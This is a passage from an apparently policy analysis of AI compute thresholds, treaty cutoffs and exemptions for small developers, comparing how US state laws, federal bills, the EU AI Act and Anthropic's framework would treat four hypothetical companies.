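| Large company's leading model, 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy distilled from that model, nearly as good, 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up's model, nearly as good, 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |

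Only the last rule covers all three capable models, though like any capability test it cannot cover them before training. It also covers the mediocre model, but the developer could get that model removed if the law had a procedure like the EU's for contesting coverage. The EU Act comes closest to this arrangement, since a model can enter the upper tier because of its compute or because the Commission decides it should.

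### Lower cutoffs in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements use much lower figures because they aim to stop or slow AI development. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would also have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

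Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which is a comfortable margin today. But after two more years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same ability would take 2.8 × 10^22 operations, and the 16 chips could finish in 50 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, although compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than the location of chips.

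Plan A, another proposal, would make algorithmic progress public. According to the commenter backslashN, the rationale was that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use the new methods for anything dangerous. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for this idea because it suggests that unmonitored computers could become dangerous much sooner. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than expected under the plan and that a pause could not last as long.

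Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26 operations. By the earlier estimate, that is about 26,000 H100s running for three months, which would be hard to hide. Another year of sixfold improvement would reduce the number to about 4,300 chips. Monitoring could still find a cluster of that size, but inspectors would have many more clusters to check.

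### Counting a company's compute

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that produce better methods, and a cutoff for individual training runs doesn't count those experiments. McCandlish likewise wants policymakers to consider models' abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research along with the size of single runs.

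California may start collecting some of this information. In November a panel of four experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants to let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. A disclosure rule would cover a company whose best methods came from thousands of small experiments, even if it never trained a model above 10^26.

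CalMatters lists no proposal from the panel to change the cutoff itself. The Department of Technology could still recommend a change in its first yearly review, which is due less than a month after Anthropic published its figures.

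## Small developers: who each rule covers and the case for exempting them

If California changes its compute cutoff, it will also change which small companies the law exempts. Four hypothetical companies show how differently existing rules and proposals treat developers of different sizes. Each has had steady revenue and spending for three years and pays $2 per chip-hour for computing.

- **A** is a technology company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, including several billion from AI. It spends $8 billion a year on AI development and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
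- **B** is a laboratory with no product. It earns $10 million a year from research contracts, spends $1.5 billion a year on development and has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of about $278 million.
- **C** is a start-up that used 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million of compute, to fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The original developer had used 4 × 10^25.
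- **D** sells a model that matches the best models of a year ago, although training took only 4 × 10^25 operations and $56 million of compute. D has $60 million in yearly revenue and spends $150 million a year on AI.

Two proposals use a size test that developers can meet through either revenue or spending. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A proposed Massachusetts House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, uses nearly the same test to define large developers but keeps the 10^26-operation cutoff. An earlier Massachusetts bill, *Senate No. 2630*, used California's revenue-only test.

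| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Upper tier | Probably none before a European release | None | Upper tier, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| Original RAISE Act (replaced) | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Heavier duties | Light duties, no fines | None | None |
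| Michigan bill | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Bottom tier | None | None |
| Massachusetts amendment | Large | Large | None | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Must stop | Must stop | Possibly must stop | Must stop |

### Why B, C and D get the results they do

B spent $4.5 billion over 36 months, more than four times the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, but its $30 million of revenue is below the $50 million that the tier also requires.

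The three state laws also put B in their lower tier, because the tiers depend only on revenue. B's duties in that tier are even lighter than they seem. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must produce a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, but B has no customers. B must still report critical safety incidents, but most kinds of incident count only if there is an injury. The Massachusetts amendment and Anthropic's framework cover B fully because B's spending alone is enough to qualify.

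The FRONTIER Act does at least cover B. The sponsors' June draft had a revenue minimum even for ordinary frontier developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy and technology think tank FPF. A laboratory with no sales would have had no duties under that draft.

D falls outside every American law and bill in the table except the proposed pause. D is roughly the kind of company to expect from the efficiency trend. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train last year takes 4 × 10^25 now. The EU presumes that D's model has high-impact capabilities, though D could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. In Michigan, a second training run of the same size within 12 months would raise D's compute spending to $111 million and bring it under the bill, even if the second model were no better than the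 first.

C avoids the EU's duties because its fine-tuning used 2.5% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. Had C started from a weaker model that took 2 × 10^24 operations, the same work would have equaled half the original compute, and C would probably have become a provider in the lower tier. Under the Sanders bill, C's position depends on whether the original developer's operations count. If they do, C must stop work on a system to which it added $1.4 million of compute.

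### The case for sparing small companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The opinion newsletter amuse argued in September 2026 that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays, hire people for the paperwork and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a 12-engineer laboratory cannot. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, makes the same argument, but EconoTimes' report on his remarks, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, gives no dollar estimate.

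Suppose it costs $5 million a year to maintain a safety framework, hire an outside evaluator and employ staff to manage both. That is 0.025% of A's revenue and about 8% of D's. It is half of B's revenue but only about 0.33% of what B spends on development, so B could easily afford it. The fixed-cost argument is therefore a good reason to exempt D but not B.

New York also requires companies above its revenue cutoff to pay the expenses of the new state office in "pro rata shares". The law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If eight companies split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million cutoff and about 0.006% for A.

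Delay can hurt a small company more than paperwork does. amuse points out that an order to stop development may put a small developer out of business even if the developer wins its case, because investors and engineers will have left by then. This concern applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which can cover any frontier developer. The newsletter also warns of a shortage of licensed assessors, but it acknowledges that only the very large tier must hire one. A shortage would therefore affect small companies less directly, though it could still hurt a growing company about to enter that tier.

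Small companies also give large ones competition. According to EconoTimes, Sacks has argued that focused models can compete with closed ones on price and speed while remaining useful. If compliance costs kept small companies out of the market, customers would pay more and depend on fewer suppliers.

Another reason to exempt small developers is to protect research. Academics and independent researchers often fine-tune open-weight models on a much smaller scale than C, sometimes to find out how easily safeguards can be removed. Requiring a safety plan and an outside audit for each project would end much of that work. Exempting universities helps only some of these researchers. New York's exemption, for instance, does not mention independent researchers or non-profit laboratories, so they have to rely on the compute cutoff.

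Regulators also have limited time. An agency with 20 specialists could assign two to each of ten leading developers. If the law covered a hundred developers, each specialist would have to cover five, and most of those developers would probably have less dangerous models. The EU's AI Office similarly focused on a few developers when it sent its first safety questions to only about ten companies.

### The case against an exemption

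D has only $60 million in revenue, but a pathogen made with its help would be just as deadly as one made with a larger developer's help. California's legislature conceded this in SB 53's finding on smaller companies. In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from the one the state enacted, contains nearly the same finding and also states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

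Both texts leave future catastrophic risks from smaller companies to later legislation. That works only if someone notices the risks in time, and companies the law doesn't cover don't have to report anything. Legislators might learn of the danger from a journalist, from an attack, or from tests of a similar model at a larger company.

They might also act too late. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind American ones. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed the original bill. If a state waited until a leading model proved dangerous and then moved at New York's speed, followers would probably have matched the model long before the new law applied to them.

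The usual reply is that a model like D's adds little danger if people can already use last year's leading models. This is convincing only if D's safeguards are as good as the leaders' were. A large company can monitor its customers and block suspicious requests. If D publishes its model's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards and run it privately. An older capability may therefore become more dangerous when a small company offers it.

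The leaders' head start gives others time to prepare. When a leading model finds software flaws, companies can fix them before weaker models are able to find them. Preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer, since it may require vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation. Exempting followers is therefore easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Sacks argues that ordinary lawsuits already give developers a strong reason to be careful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. This argument is stronger for large developers than for small ones, because a company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $200 million of damage or $2 billion. Safety duties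 before release therefore matter most for small companies.

### Staying just below a cutoff

A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Under SB 53, this 10% cut can spare the developer all duties related to that model. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, better methods would make up the difference in about three weeks.

Large companies would gain more from this than start-ups, because a start-up above the cutoff has only light duties to avoid. Company A would remain a large frontier developer because of its existing model, but the heavier duties would not apply to a smaller new model.

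Companies have less scope to avoid the revenue cutoff. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. A company with $499 million in revenue would need about $11 million in extra sales to come out ahead. It would be better off staying below the cutoff than ending the year at $505 million, so it might delay some December sales until January. But a company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $510 million in under two weeks, so few fast-growing companies would gain much by waiting.

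The FRONTIER Act would give B a reason to keep its model inside the laboratory, where outsiders know least about it. B can remain in the bottom tier indefinitely, however much it spends, if its revenue averages no more than about $16.7 million a year. It would need a safety framework and yearly audits if it released a successful product, but not if it only used the model internally.

Few developers publish their training compute, so it is hard to tell whether developers already aim for totals just below the cutoff. Efficient training probably explains Anthropic's low totals better than avoidance does, since the company reports on its models below 10^26 anyway.

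### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 cutoff

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of using regulation against smaller rivals. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he blamed the company for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit the whole industry. Anthropic had also praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies when it endorsed the bill.

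The argument became more specific in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's AEGIS draft. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the compute cutoff of 10^25 operations.

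Whether he was right depends on whether the draft also has a size test. Anthropic's framework does, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that the rules should apply only to companies that pass it. Accounts of the draft are less clear. 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute cutoff, and Baker Botts describes the revenue and spending test as part of the framework, not the draft. Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom thezvi quotes, said the draft closely matches the framework, and Anthropic's Anthony Cimino called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. These remarks suggest, but don't establish, that the draft includes the size test.

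If the draft includes the test, Sacks's warning about start-ups is mostly wrong. D would be exempt until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. The framework also adjusts the revenue figure for inflation, so rising prices alone would not bring more companies under it.

Established software companies would have more reason to worry. The framework does not define "AI-derived revenue", so if a company adds an AI assistant to its accounting software, it is unclear whether it must count the whole subscription or only the extra charge for the assistant. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many such companies could afford even if they are far from the frontier.

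Without a size test, Sacks would be largely right about the direction of change. D would have the same duties as A, including outside evaluation. Many venture-funded start-ups can find $14 million, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. "Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because many start-ups build on other companies' models, as C does, and never train one of that size.

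Anthropic has mostly responded in public to other complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite the preemption wording. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Cimino answers four criticisms, none of which concerns the compute cutoff. Anthropic could have answered much of Sacks's objection by confirming the size test in one sentence.

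Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes reports that he objected to a cutoff of about 10^25 operations, roughly 100 times below the 10^27 or so associated with leading models. But Anthropic models have advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times that cutoff, so the largest training runs are a poor guide to where the frontier begins.

### Whether the rules or the exemptions favour incumbents

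Large AI companies have asked for many of these rules, which makes critics suspicious. According to amuse, OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act, and Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for regulation. Established companies have an incentive to favour duties that they can afford and their rivals cannot.

That motive doesn't determine what a law does. Under the three state laws, A pays for a safety framework and faces fines, B has few duties and faces no fines, and C and D have no duties. A company trying to burden start-ups would have little reason to support such laws. The charge better fits a law with no size test, such as the early July 2025 version of SB 53.

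Exemptions can also help incumbents. Under SB 53, a developer with $600 million in revenue has the same duties as A. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they take 0.8% of its revenue, over 30 times A's share. Companies of this size are often the most serious challengers to the leaders, and the sudden increase in duties past the threshold makes their growth more expensive.

An incumbent can also benefit from another company's exemption. If it bought 30% of a small developer without gaining control, its revenue would usually not count toward the small developer's total. The small developer would keep its light duties, and the incumbent could profit from the small developer's research. An exemption may also make it harder for a company to sell to hospitals or banks that prefer a supplier with an independent audit.

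On balance, the claim that these laws crush start-ups is weak as long as the laws include a size test. The stronger competition argument concerns medium-sized companies, and raising the cutoff would only move the problem to slightly larger companies. Duties that increase gradually with company size would help medium-sized companies more.

### Middle courses

LawAI, for which Arnold and Bernardo wrote their comments on California's draft report, recommends combining compute thresholds with tiers, exemptions and more than one definition. The state laws already have tiers, but their lower tier requires too little of a company like B. A better version would require every frontier developer to protect its parameters, test for a few of the worst dangers and report escapes or thefts even if nobody is hurt. The yearly audit, quarterly summaries and detailed framework would apply only to larger companies.

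Penalties could also vary with size. Anthropic's framework would scale them with worldwide revenue, which would make B's fines too small. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $200 million for A but only $100,000 for B. If the law used the larger of revenue and development spending, B's fine would be $15 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for each violation could be too harsh for a young start-up, because it is the same as the maximum for A.

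Governments could also pay for some of the tests. Anthropic's framework proposes public or pooled funding for evaluators, and eventually a government agency able to evaluate models itself. A law could then require D to submit its model for a free test if the model scored above a set level on a capability index, without making D hire an auditor. amuse suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one evaluator to another, so that they could change evaluators without repeating a year's work. That would help medium-sized companies most, since each repeated test takes a larger share of their budget.

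Different harms can also have different size tests. The Illinois bill that acknowledged future risks from small companies set a $500 million revenue cutoff for plans on catastrophic risk. For child-safety plans, it used $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with at least a million monthly users. The lower cutoff is sensible because a chatbot can harm a child even if its model is far from the frontier. But the bill defines a child-safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model, which leaves out most of the smaller companies that the lower cutoff seems meant to reach.

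None of these measures would reliably reach C, or a hobbyist who fine-tunes a dangerous model at home. For such cases, Anthropic's framework recommends public spending on defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These defences would help no matter which developer's model an attacker used, but they take years to build.
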